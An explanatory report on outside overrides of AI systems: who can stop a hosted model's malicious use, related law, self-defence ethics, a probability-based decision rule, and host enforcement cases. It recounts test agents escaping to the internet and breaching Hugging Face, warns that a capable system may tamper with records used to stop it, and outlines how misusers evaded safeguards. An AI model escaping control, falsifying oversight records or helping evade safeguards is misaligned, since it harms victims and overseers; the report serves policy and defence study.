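# Outside overrides of AI systems: how third parties can stop malicious use, and the legal and safety problems this raises

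## What an outside override is and whom it overrides

An outside override is a mechanism that lets someone other than the person directing an AI system stop, restrict or redirect it against that person's will. The holder may be the company that runs the model on its servers (the host), a data-centre operator, a chip maker, a court, a government or an independent body. The usual reason for an override is that some people use AI systems to commit crimes and will not switch off a system that is helping them. Hosts already routinely ban accounts, which is one kind of override. Anthropic, which develops and hosts the Claude models, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only bans with enough detail to study.

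A case Anthropic disclosed in 2025 shows how the parties' interests divide. According to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*, a customer used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's model write and run software, to extort at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare, emergency services and government. The customer used the tool to automate reconnaissance and threatened to publish personal data unless victims paid, in some cases six-figure sums. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation. The customer clearly wanted the model to keep working. The victims wanted the attack stopped, but they had no access to the account and may not have known that an AI model was involved. A court could have ordered Anthropic to act, but only after someone brought a case.

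The customer here is the *controller*: the person or organisation directing what an AI system does at a given moment, whether as user, customer or operator. Everyone else is a *third party*, including the host, even though the model runs on its machines. The customer was engaged in *malicious misuse*, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious unlawful harm. Malfunctions, however damaging, and systems acting against everyone's wishes do not count as misuse.

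The definition includes the words "at a given moment" because a system's controller can change. Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on a hosted model. When a member of the public gives the assistant instructions, that person is the controller and the travel company is a third party. When the company sets the same model to work overnight on its own accounts, the company is the controller. When a host runs its own model for its own purposes, the host is the controller, so its power to close accounts is no longer an outside override. Only someone outside the host, such as a court or the owner of the data centre, can then override the system from outside.

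### The chain of parties

A hosted model reaches its user through a chain of suppliers, each of which sees something different. The chip maker knows who bought its chips, but once they are installed, it ordinarily can't see what they compute or switch them off. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that came out of a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and officials, describes hardware features that could change this. These features would show providers of computing power who is running what, where and how much, and could halt a job that failed an authentication check. The agenda identifies engineering as the main obstacle.

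The data-centre operator sees its tenants, their bills, their power draw and the volume of their traffic. In the extortion case, the tenant would have been the host or the host's cloud supplier, and the operator could not have seen the extortionist among all the other users. The operator can cut power, machines or network connections, but it cannot easily pick out one tenant's bad customer.

The host is much better placed. It holds the account and payment details and, unless it has promised not to look, the requests and answers. It can block a single answer, slow or suspend an account, or withdraw a model altogether. But it can't always tell from this information whether a user is malicious. Song and colleagues point out that a harmful-looking conversation may come from someone usefully testing the system's defences, while malicious users spread their work over several accounts and disguise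 their requests.

Between the host and the public there is often a business customer, such as the travel company. It knows its own users and can cancel one person's login or revoke the passwords and digital keys that give the assistant access to a mailbox or a payment system. The host may see only a single business account with everyone's requests pooled in it, and can then stop one abuser only by cutting off the whole business or asking it to act. The end user knows what the system is being used for and can close the session at any time, but a user who is misusing the system will not do so.

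Two parties are outside the chain. The victim sees the attack arrive and can block it at the edge of its own network, usually without knowing where it started. A court or government learns about the attack from others and normally responds by ordering one of the suppliers to act.

The nearer a party is to the controller, the better it can tell misuse from lawful work and the more narrowly it can target a stop. A stop far up the chain affects more bystanders but is harder for the controller to escape by opening a new account or changing supplier. No position in the chain allows a stop that is both narrow and hard to escape. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, reaches a similar view of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and code instead of only answering questions. The developer, the business deploying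 the agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of it.

The chain is shorter when someone uses an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has published, because anyone can download it and run it without the developer's involvement. If the extortionist had run one on a home computer, no host could have closed the account and no data centre could have cut the power. The remaining ways to stop the extortion would have been through the chip, the network, the victim's own defences and the police.

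### What an override is not

People often use "kill switch" for things that would not have stopped the extortionist, such as the user's own stop button. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Perez explains that the provider must build in that ability and the organisation deploying the system must ensure that oversight happens in practice, but that neither duty settles who may order a halt. Such a button protects a controller from a system that goes wrong, but it doesn't protect others from a malicious controller, who decides whether to press it.

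A model's refusal of a harmful request also differs from an override. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and the model then makes each refusal itself, with no person deciding at the time. A controller may get around a refusal by rephrasing the request or splitting it into pieces that look innocent. An override does not depend on the model's cooperation because, as Perez explains, a model asked to send an email only produces a request to send it, and an ordinary program with access to the account does the sending. Revoking the program's credentials, closing the account or cutting the connection stops the activity whatever the model produces.

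Filters placed in front of a model are a borderline case. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used separate classifiers to divert requests touching on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. This can feel like a refusal to the user, but by the definition used here it is a mild outside override, because the host restricts what the controller can do and can tighten or loosen the restriction without retraining the model. Song and colleagues note that whether a filter counts as part of the system or as a control on it depends on where one draws the system's boundary. For someone designing an override, the practical test is who can change the filter and against whose wishes.

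The most troublesome confusion is between an outside override and the shutdown of a system that has escaped everyone's control. In July 2026, as Perez recounts, some 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking ability found a way to communicate with one another and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it out without knowing who was behind it, and four days passed before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own. The measures that stopped those agents would presumably have stopped a human customer directing the same attack, and much of what a host can do to stop a human customer, such as closing an account, also works against a runaway agent.

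The trigger, meaning the evidence or event that permits use of the switch, has to differ between misuse and loss of control. A probe of a company's network looks much the same whether it comes from an intruder or a security tester the company hired, so a host that wants to stop misuse needs evidence of purpose and permission, and it should expect the controller to dispute that evidence. When control is lost, the system is doing what nobody asked, and the controller can usually confirm this and has every reason to help. A low threshold is tolerable in that case because the stop overrides nobody's wishes, but the same threshold for misuse would cut off many lawful users on suspicion. However, Perez warns that a capable system may tamper with the records on which the decision to stop it depends.

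A victim under attack doesn't need to know which of the two it is facing. Hugging Face, for example, was entitled to block the intrusion in either case. A host does need to know before it bans a customer. If it builds a single switch for both purposes, it should write a separate rule for each.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that the picture of a red button misleads lawmakers, because it treats stopping as a piece of equipment when it is mostly a matter of institutions. He breaks any stop into four questions, which are what can be interrupted (technical affordances), who may do it (interruption authority), what evidence justifies it (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence (epistemic standing). His simplest example is the emergency button on an escalator. The table compares his answers for that button with those the extortion case seems to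 call for.

| Question | Escalator button | Customer attacking networks through a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What can be interrupted? | The moving stairs, at once and in general safely | An account, the agent's credentials or the whole model; stolen data stays stolen |
| Who may do it? | Anyone present, with penalties for misuse | The host; a court or agency by order; the victim on its own network only |
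| On what evidence? | A hazard visible as it happens | Signs of an attack, plus reason to think the target has not consented |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | The host's investigators, the victim, and the customer, who may have an innocent explanation |

Good answers to some of the questions do not make up for a missing one, as the US government's intervention against Fable 5 shows. On June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to it and to Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic could cut off access but could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until July 1. In Perez's reading, the technical means existed but everything else was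 in dispute: whether the decision belonged to the company, the state or both, what evidence would justify stopping such a widely used service, and above all who should have the last word on whether the model was safe. The technical means were arguably also too coarse for the order, since users it did not cover lost access too, though they had misused nothing.

The answers must also fit together. Perez describes a recurring mismatch with AI agents: the body with legal authority to halt a system may lack the technical ability, whoever is best placed to notice the danger may have neither, and the party that profits from continued operation has little incentive to interrupt it. In the extortion case, these could easily be the court, the victim and the host. A working design has to get the victim's report to someone who can assess it and stop the system in time. It also has to specify who is responsible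 for a mistaken stop and when service resumes. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found the existing rules thin on these points.

### From device kill switches to SB 1047

The idea is older than AI. An emergency stop on a lathe or an amusement ride protects the people near the machine, who would normally want it used. Later devices had switches that worked remotely and were used against whoever held the machine. Police fit "bait cars" with a cut-off that they can trigger while a thief is driving. Since 2015 California has required smartphones to have a function that lets the owner disable a lost or stolen phone. Software companies have built similar switches into their products, and not only to stop crime. Some can disable a program because the customer has not paid a maintenance fee.

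In 2024, California's legislature applied the idea to the largest AI models in a bill called SB 1047. Michigan Public (2024) described the bill's "kill switch" as meant for systems that people misused or that went rogue, the two purposes separated above. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill initially covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, along with certain expensive adaptations of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, to the extent that the developer controlled them. The duty did not extend to copies that others had downloaded and controlled.

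The bill also required the developer to weigh the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and to describe in a written protocol the conditions under which it would act. The developer therefore had to be able to shut its model down, but it decided when to do so. The bill gave no official the means to shut a model down directly, although the Attorney General could sue over violations and ask a court for an injunction. A full shutdown would have been an extremely blunt outside override if the customer was malicious, but no outside override at all if the developer was, since the developer controlled it.

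A less noticed clause came closer to an outside override. Companies operating large computing clusters had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, establish the customer's business purpose and means of payment, and record the internet addresses from which the customer connected. They also had to be able to promptly shut down the resources that the customer was using to train *or operate* models. The cluster operator was therefore a third party able to override a controller it could name, its customer, and it had at least some information for telling customers apart. The clause did not specify what evidence the operator should have before shutting a customer down.

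The governor vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by their size and cost, since smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict rules regardless of whether a system was used in risky settings. He did not mention the shutdown duty, so the veto is poor evidence of what he thought of it.

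SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down models under their control, but its successor, SB 53, does not. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), noted this difference and proposed only that developers disclose whether they had that ability. The enacted law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), omits even the disclosure requirement. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow it. The law therefore requires a developer to keep a shutdown ability only if its framework promises one, and no developer has to make that promise.

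## Deciding when intervention is justified

SB 1047 did not specify how sure a cluster operator had to be of wrongdoing before cutting off a customer. In October 2026, as lawmakers were proposing new AI kill switches, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) still called the conditions for using one "dangerously unclear" in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*

Philosophers and courts have long argued about when one person may harm another to protect a third. Most of their examples involve guns and grenades, and a bullet wound is a far greater harm than the loss of an account. Their reasoning still applies, because an outside override also imposes a loss on someone against their will to spare others a greater one.

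The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two main ways to justify harming someone. The person may be *liable* to the harm, usually because they are responsible for an unjust threat. They then have no right against the harm needed to stop them, no complaint and no claim to compensation. Alternatively, the harm may be the *lesser evil*. The person then keeps their right, but a good that substantially outweighs the harm overrides it, and most people think the person deserves compensation. The extortionist who used Claude Code was liable to lose the account. If Anthropic had withdrawn the whole model to stop the attack, only the lesser-evil argument could have justified the losses to its other customers, who were not liable.

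### The tests, and how they apply to AI

*Seriousness* is the easiest test to apply. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman can avoid a slap only by killing her attacker with a flamethrower, and nearly everyone agrees that she must take the slap. Using a model to write fake restaurant reviews is wrong, and the host may enforce its terms of service against a customer who does it, but no court should order a data centre to cut the power to stop it.

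*Imminence* is more contested. Self-defence law traditionally requires that an attack be about to happen. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019), a law review article, argues for dropping the requirement because it forbids force even when force is the only way to prevent the attack. A defender of the requirement can reply that early claims of necessity are usually weak, since a distant attack leaves time for a warning, an investigation or a change of mind.

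A Canadian case shows the risk of a host acting only on imminent threats. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained that an automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI did not tell the police. The company has since loosened its criteria because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of planned violence to a chatbot, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province has sued the company for failing to notify the authorities.

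A host that sees only part of a plan often can't tell whether an attack is imminent, so imminence is a poor absolute requirement for intervention. It is more useful for deciding how long there is to investigate. But the one account that belonged to a killer stands out in hindsight, and the letter gives no figure for similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone.

In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar (2012) tests whether a harm is necessary by comparing the defender's options in pairs. A reasonable person with the defender's evidence has to judge whether the extra harm risked by the harsher option is worth the extra protection it gives. Lazar shows that it is inadequate to define a harm as necessary if nothing milder would avert the threat, because options can differ in how likely they are to work. Suppose a defender can shoot an attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of stopping her,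 or disarm her and break a rib, with a 0.5 chance. Requiring the milder option whenever it has some chance of working would give the victim's interests hardly any weight, while always allowing the more effective option would let a defender kill for even a 0.05 improvement in the chance of success.

Policy writers often call the same idea the *least restrictive effective means*. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, tell officials to look for the least disruptive mechanism that will halt the incident. Against a malicious user of a commercial model, their options include blocking internet addresses and restricting access to the model. They expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require broader measures. The means must be effective as well as least restrictive, so a host need not try a measure that it expects to fail. Slowing down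 the extortionist's account would have been less restrictive than suspending it, but it might not have stopped the threats, because someone who has already copied the data needs few further requests to write them.

An override may be unnecessary if someone else can stop the attack with less harm. *Necessity and Other-Defence*, a philosophy paper, considers an attack that one rescuer could stop by inflicting five units of harm and another by inflicting three. It argues that only three units are necessary, whoever inflicts them, because the purpose of defence is to avert the threat, not to punish. If a government can stop an attack only by shutting down a whole model, but the host can and will stop it by suspending one account, the government's shutdown is unnecessary. The paper permits more harm when a defender cannot know whether the other will act. An agency therefore has a moral as well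 as a practical reason to set up a way of reaching the host quickly.

Judging *proportionality* means weighing the harm an intervention does against the harm it averts, and how much harm is acceptable depends on who suffers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who can fend off an attacker only with a grenade that will also hurt a bystander. He may harm the attacker more than the attacker threatens to harm him, but injuring the bystander is justified only if the good achieved is considerably greater than the harm. When an AI service is suspended to stop malicious use, its other customers are in the bystander's position.

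The law on emergency police entry also sets a standard of evidence. In *Case v. Montana* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld officers' warrantless entry into the home of a man whose former girlfriend had reported that he was threatening suicide and might have shot himself. Before entering, the officers had knocked, shouted through a window and seen an empty holster and what looked like a note. The Court held that police need an "objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be. It distinguished this standard from the reasonable suspicion that permits a brief street stop, and it declined to require probable cause, which it regarded as a standard for criminal investigations.

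The ruling governs police entry into homes and does not apply directly to private hosts, but two of its features are worth copying. It sets a demanding standard for emergency entry without requiring proof of a crime. It also lets officers who enter to give aid search only as far as the emergency and their own safety require. By analogy, a host that freezes an account to stop an attack should not treat the freeze as permission to read years of unrelated conversations.

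### A decision rule

None of these tests says how probable the misuse has to be. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, noted that almost nothing in the voluminous literature on self-defence addresses the question. A simple comparison of expected losses can supply a figure. Let *p* be the probability that the controller is misusing the system, *H* the harm the misuse would cause, and *e* the share of that harm a stop would avert. Let *C* be the loss to the controller if innocent, and *B* the loss to bystanders, who suffer it either way. A stop is worth making when

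*p* × *e* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C* + *B*

Rearranged, the rule requires *p* to exceed (*C* + *B*) / (*e* × *H* + *C*). It leaves out a guilty controller's losses, which is acceptable when the loss is an account but not when the stop could injure someone.

Suppose an attack would cause $10 million of harm, intervening would prevent half of it, and an innocent controller would lose $50,000. Suspending one account costs bystanders nothing, so *p* must exceed 50,000 / 5,050,000, or about 1%. Stopping a shared service for a day costs bystanders $4 million, so *p* must exceed 4,050,000 / 5,050,000, or about 80%. The table adds two milder measures. All figures are illustrative.

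| Measure | *e* | *C* | *B* | Worth making if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow one account | 0.05 | $1,000 | $0 | 0.2% |
| Suspend one account | 0.5 | $50,000 | $0 | 1% |
| Pause a shared service for an hour | 0.5 | $2,000 | $167,000 | 3.4% |
| Stop a shared service for a day | 0.5 | $50,000 | $4 million | 80% |

A stop that passes this rule is better than doing nothing, which makes it proportionate. To show that it is also necessary, the host must make Lazar's comparison with the alternatives. Suppose the attacker has several accounts, but the host knows of only one. Stopping the service would avert 90% of the harm, while suspending the known account would avert 50%. Even if the host is certain of the misuse, the extra 40% is worth $4 million, which is what the bystanders would lose, so stopping the service is no better than suspending the account. The 80% threshold matters only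 when the host cannot single out the account.

The rule also justifies intervention too easily, because it counts a dollar lost by an innocent person the same as a dollar saved. Under the lesser-evil argument, the harm prevented must substantially exceed the harm caused. If innocent losses count for just a quarter more than their face value, the day-long stop is unjustified even when the host is certain. The probability needed to justify the account suspension barely changes, to about 1.2%.

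The value of *e* needs as much scrutiny as the value of *p*. After the Tumbler Ridge shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. A ban prevents only the harm that the person cannot do through another account, another supplier or a downloaded model.

Finally, *H* may be smaller than it looks if some victims don't want help. An organisation negotiating with an extortionist might fear that a sudden cut-off would provoke the release of its data. Some philosophers think it is wrong to act on behalf of a victim who validly refuses help. One version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Jonathan Parry, leaves refusing victims out of the proportionality calculation. If the $10 million were spread evenly over the 17 organisations in the extortion case, one willing victim would be enough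 to justify suspending the account. Stopping the shared service would require at least 14 willing victims, even if the host were certain.

### The base-rate problem

A threshold of 1% is hard to meet on a service with very many users. Suppose, again for illustration, that a host has 1.2 billion users, of whom 1 in 100,000 is malicious, and a very good detector that catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones.

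The detector flags 11,880 of the 12,000 malicious users, but it also flags about 1.2 million innocent people. Only about 1% of the flags are right, because innocent users outnumber malicious ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

Only 0.98% of the flags are correct, just below the 0.99% threshold for suspending an account. If the host suspended everyone the detector flagged, it would avert about $59.4 billion of harm and cost innocent users about $60 billion. These totals are close only because of the numbers chosen, but they show that a 99% detection rate does not by itself justify suspension. Slowing the flagged accounts while someone looks more closely is justified, because the threshold for that is 0.2%.

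The only real figure to compare with these is a different kind of number, a count of referrals to law enforcement. OpenAI says it made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people referred were planning violence. They also can't tell how many malicious users there were, because the figure counts only the cases OpenAI chose to refer.

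Further evidence can raise *p* quickly if it is independent of the first flag. The size of the increase depends on how much more common the new sign is among malicious users than among innocent ones. The detector's flag is 990 times as common among malicious users, which raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1%. A second, independent sign that is 100 times as common among them would raise it to about 50%. Reaching the 80% needed for the day-long stop would require a second sign that is about 400 times as common.

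### Research that looks like misuse

Independent detectors are hard to build because false alarms are concentrated among people whose legitimate work looks malicious. Security testers write code that breaks into networks, and biologists ask how viruses spread. If 1 user in 1,000 did such work, and the detector flagged all of them and no other innocent user, its false-alarm rate would be the 0.1% assumed above. A second detector reading the same conversations would flag the same people, making the host more confident without any new evidence. Cutting off these users may also do more harm than cutting off most others. A hospital could easily lose more than $50,000 if its security team lost its tools during an attack.

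The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a closely similar case, in which a murderer has escaped from prison and his innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down, rings a stranger's doorbell to ask to use the phone. She has seen the news, mistakes him for the murderer, and takes aim at him. She is not to blame for her mistake, but the twin has done nothing to lose his rights. The encyclopedia contrasts people like the twin with a prankster who points a realistic fake gun at someone. Many think the prankster has no complaint if the victim fights back.

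A hired security tester is much closer to the twin than to the prankster but, unlike the twin, knows the work looks like an attack. It seems fair for a host to ask testers to register their work in advance, provided that registering is easy and the host keeps the information confidential. Treating every unregistered user as an attacker would be unfair, since students and independent researchers may have nobody to vouch for them.

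For network attacks, the best evidence usually comes from the target. A tester should have a contract that names the systems to be tested and the dates, and the host can check it with the target organisation, using contact details found independently. If the organisation denies agreeing to the test, malicious use is much more likely. A ransom note, a stolen payment card, or a new account opened to continue work the host has just banned is also strong evidence of malicious use. Technical skill and an alarming subject are weak evidence, because legitimate testing involves both.

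Biology is harder, because there may be no identifiable target to call and the harm may come long after the conversation. The host has to rely on evidence about the person, such as an employer who confirms the project, approval from a biosafety committee, or questions that fit the stated purpose. This evidence is weaker, since an amateur without an institution may be harmless and an employee of a respected laboratory may not be. When *p* remains uncertain and *H* is large, withholding the few most dangerous kinds of help is easier to justify than closing the account, because it prevents much of the harm and still lets an innocent researcher do most of their work.

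### When the harm would be catastrophic

A weakness of the rule is that it justifies almost anything if *H* is large enough. If the harm is $1 trillion, as one might estimate for an engineered pandemic, and the other figures stay the same, stopping the shared service for a day is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds about 1 in 123,000. The assumed share of malicious users, 1 in 100,000, already exceeds that threshold, so the rule would let the host shut down the service because of a user picked at random, with no evidence against them.

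American courts have used a test that amounts to *p* times *H* to decide when a government may restrict speech to prevent a revolution. In the prosecution of Communist Party leaders that reached the Supreme Court as *Dennis v. United States*, the appeals judge Learned Hand asked whether the "gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia. Another encyclopedia's entry, *Dennis v. United States*, reports that the government had presented no evidence that the defendants had created a present danger of revolution, and that Hand restated the test to get round this difficulty. The gravity of the harm made up for the missing evidence, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1951.

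The U.S. Supreme Court later set a minimum that gravity alone cannot satisfy. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) allows a state to punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker is aiming at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. An override can have a similar evidence floor, a minimum value of *p* that applies however large *H* is. The evidence should concern the particular controller, which rules out acting on the base rate alone, and the floor should be higher for a shared service than for one account. A floor will sometimes protect a person who goes on to do something terrible. OpenAI's requirement of credible and imminent planning had this effect in June 2025, when the company did not report the future Tumbler Ridge shooter to the police.

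Time limits are a second safeguard. In the table, cutting the stop from a day to an hour lowers the threshold from 80% to 3.4%, because a shorter stop causes smaller losses to innocent people. The lower threshold holds only if the host uses the hour to find the responsible account. Otherwise the attacker resumes when the stop ends, and *e* falls towards zero. With a limit, the holder must also justify any extension. The Supreme Court set a similar limit in *Caniglia v. Strom*, which it recounted in *Case v. Montana*. Police had entered a man's home and taken his guns after he had left for a psychiatric examination, and the justices refused to give officers an open-ended licence to enter homes as "community caretakers".

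A reviewer who did not order the stop can catch inflated figures, especially if the holder has to write down its estimates of *p*, *e* and *H* beforehand. The reviewer should look hardest at *H*. Very few of the 12,000 malicious users in the example could start a pandemic even with a model's help, so the $1 trillion figure needs a further discount to reflect how unlikely the user in question is to succeed. The reviewer should also ask about disasters the stop itself could cause, since a shutdown that locks out vaccine researchers might carry a small chance of catastrophe too. A later review cannot restore a lost day of service, so the broadest stops need at least a quick check beforehand.

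## Stopping misuse through the company that hosts the model

Hosts make most of the decisions to stop malicious users, usually before the police or a court knows about the case. They describe their methods only in outline, but the steps are fairly consistent. The host logs activity, software flags some of it, and investigators link accounts and work out what their owners were doing. The company then restricts or bans the accounts and sometimes warns others.

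### From a logged request to a ban

A host that keeps logs can review an account's history when something looks suspicious. Automated systems search this history first. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching among the company's tools. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it is accurate but finds only files that someone has already catalogued. A classifier is a model trained to estimate whether material belongs to a forbidden category. It can catch new cases but makes more mistakes.

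Misuse of a model's abilities is harder to spot than an illegal file, because a single conversation may show no sign of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles. At least 25,000 people chatted with these profiles in two weeks of April 2026. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that the studio was deceiving its customers and charging them for it.

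Investigators therefore look for links between accounts, such as shared internet addresses, identical prompt templates and common web hosting. Anthropic used such traces to connect about 70 fake news sites to one account, which it attributed to a French advertising agency. In Bangladesh, it found one operator rotating through 29 accounts to produce invented political news.

Banning linked accounts can also stop lawful work. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, and eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance jobs. In its weapons-software cases, the company banned every account it could link to the people responsible. This makes sense if the aim is to keep a person off the service, but it goes further than stopping the misuse, and a mistaken link would cut off someone uninvolved.

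A person should then review the flagged activity, since most automated flags on a large service are likely to be wrong. OpenAI says only that its team "may review" flagged content. Anthropic found the 832 accounts in its cyber-misuse study through both automated safeguards and human investigation, but it does not say how many bans of other kinds a person checks.

Finally, the host chooses a sanction and decides whom to tell. It may warn victims so that they can fix the vulnerability an attacker used, or pass evidence to the police and other hosts. It is less certain to tell the banned user. OpenAI, for example, says only that it "may" give notice and reasons.

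### Measures short of a ban

The mildest measure is to limit how fast an account can send requests. This works best against automated attacks, which can send several requests a second. A cap set at human speed would greatly slow such an attack, and people typing in a chat window would not notice it. But it would disrupt businesses that run automated software, and an attacker can get around the cap by using more accounts.

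A host can also confine risky work to weaker models. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher had spent several weeks exchanging thousands of messages with two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these two models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. It does not allege that the researcher meant any harm.

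Another option is to remove one capability, such as browsing the web or running code. OpenAI can stop a user from sharing particular content, or restrict access to one customised version of ChatGPT, while leaving the account open.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested a safeguard whose strength the host can adjust at any time. They trained a small set of extra parameters on stories and advice that followed written ethical principles, and a second set on similar text without the ethical content. They then multiplied the difference between the two sets by the chosen strength and added the result to the model's own parameters. At the standard strength, a model with 4 billion parameters resisted attacks spread over several messages about 30 percentage points more often, but it also refused harmless requests 10 to 18 points more often. A host could increase the strength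 for a suspicious session instead of ending it, although the experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Closing an account stops all of its owner's activity through it, lawful or not. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people banned from its consumer plans for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data. That helps someone who wants their old conversations, but not a business whose product has stopped working. The broadest measure is to withdraw a whole model, as Anthropic did under government order in June 2026.

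### Three cases from the threat reports

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators posed as employees of security firms and divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took.

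Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Banning each account immediately probably alerted the group, but waiting to identify every account would have allowed the intrusions to continue. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. There was evidence that it had passed its access to other teams, who might not have needed Claude to keep using it.

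A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks in the spring of 2026 was harder to identify. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, codes that let software use a model at a customer's expense. The activist's software searched for exposed keys and rotated between them, so its requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including the records of party donors and members. Anthropic disrupted the campaign, but cutting off access to Claude could not undo all the harm. The activist had already published a search service on the dark web where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name, and had tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would reinfect its systems.

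Detecting misuse early does not guarantee that it stops for good. In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays that disguised the users' locations.

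The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. It had already built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. It later added a test that failed if forbidden biology questions reached Claude. The virus research continued, with Claude helping to edit the results.

Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as the most notable, not as typical. Their reports are good evidence of what hosts can do and how attackers respond, but they can't show what share of attacks hosts miss.

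### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes totals every six months. The table combines figures from its *Platform Security* (2025) and from the 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
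| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the success rate of appeals roughly tripled. This could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that it reviewed appeals more generously, or both. Anthropic can ban accounts for being opened in an unsupported country as well as for misuse, and it does not break the totals down by reason, so the 11.4 million bans are not a count of malicious users.

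The error rate is also unknown, because only about 3.5% of bans were appealed. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million mistaken bans in total. That figure is probably much too high, since people who open fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal. The 42,000 figure is probably too low, because some people who are wrongly banned don't appeal. An independent check of a random sample of bans would give a far better estimate than either.

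OpenAI reveals less. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans, appeals or reversals. But the company reports moderation decisions and complaints in the European Union, where the law requires it.

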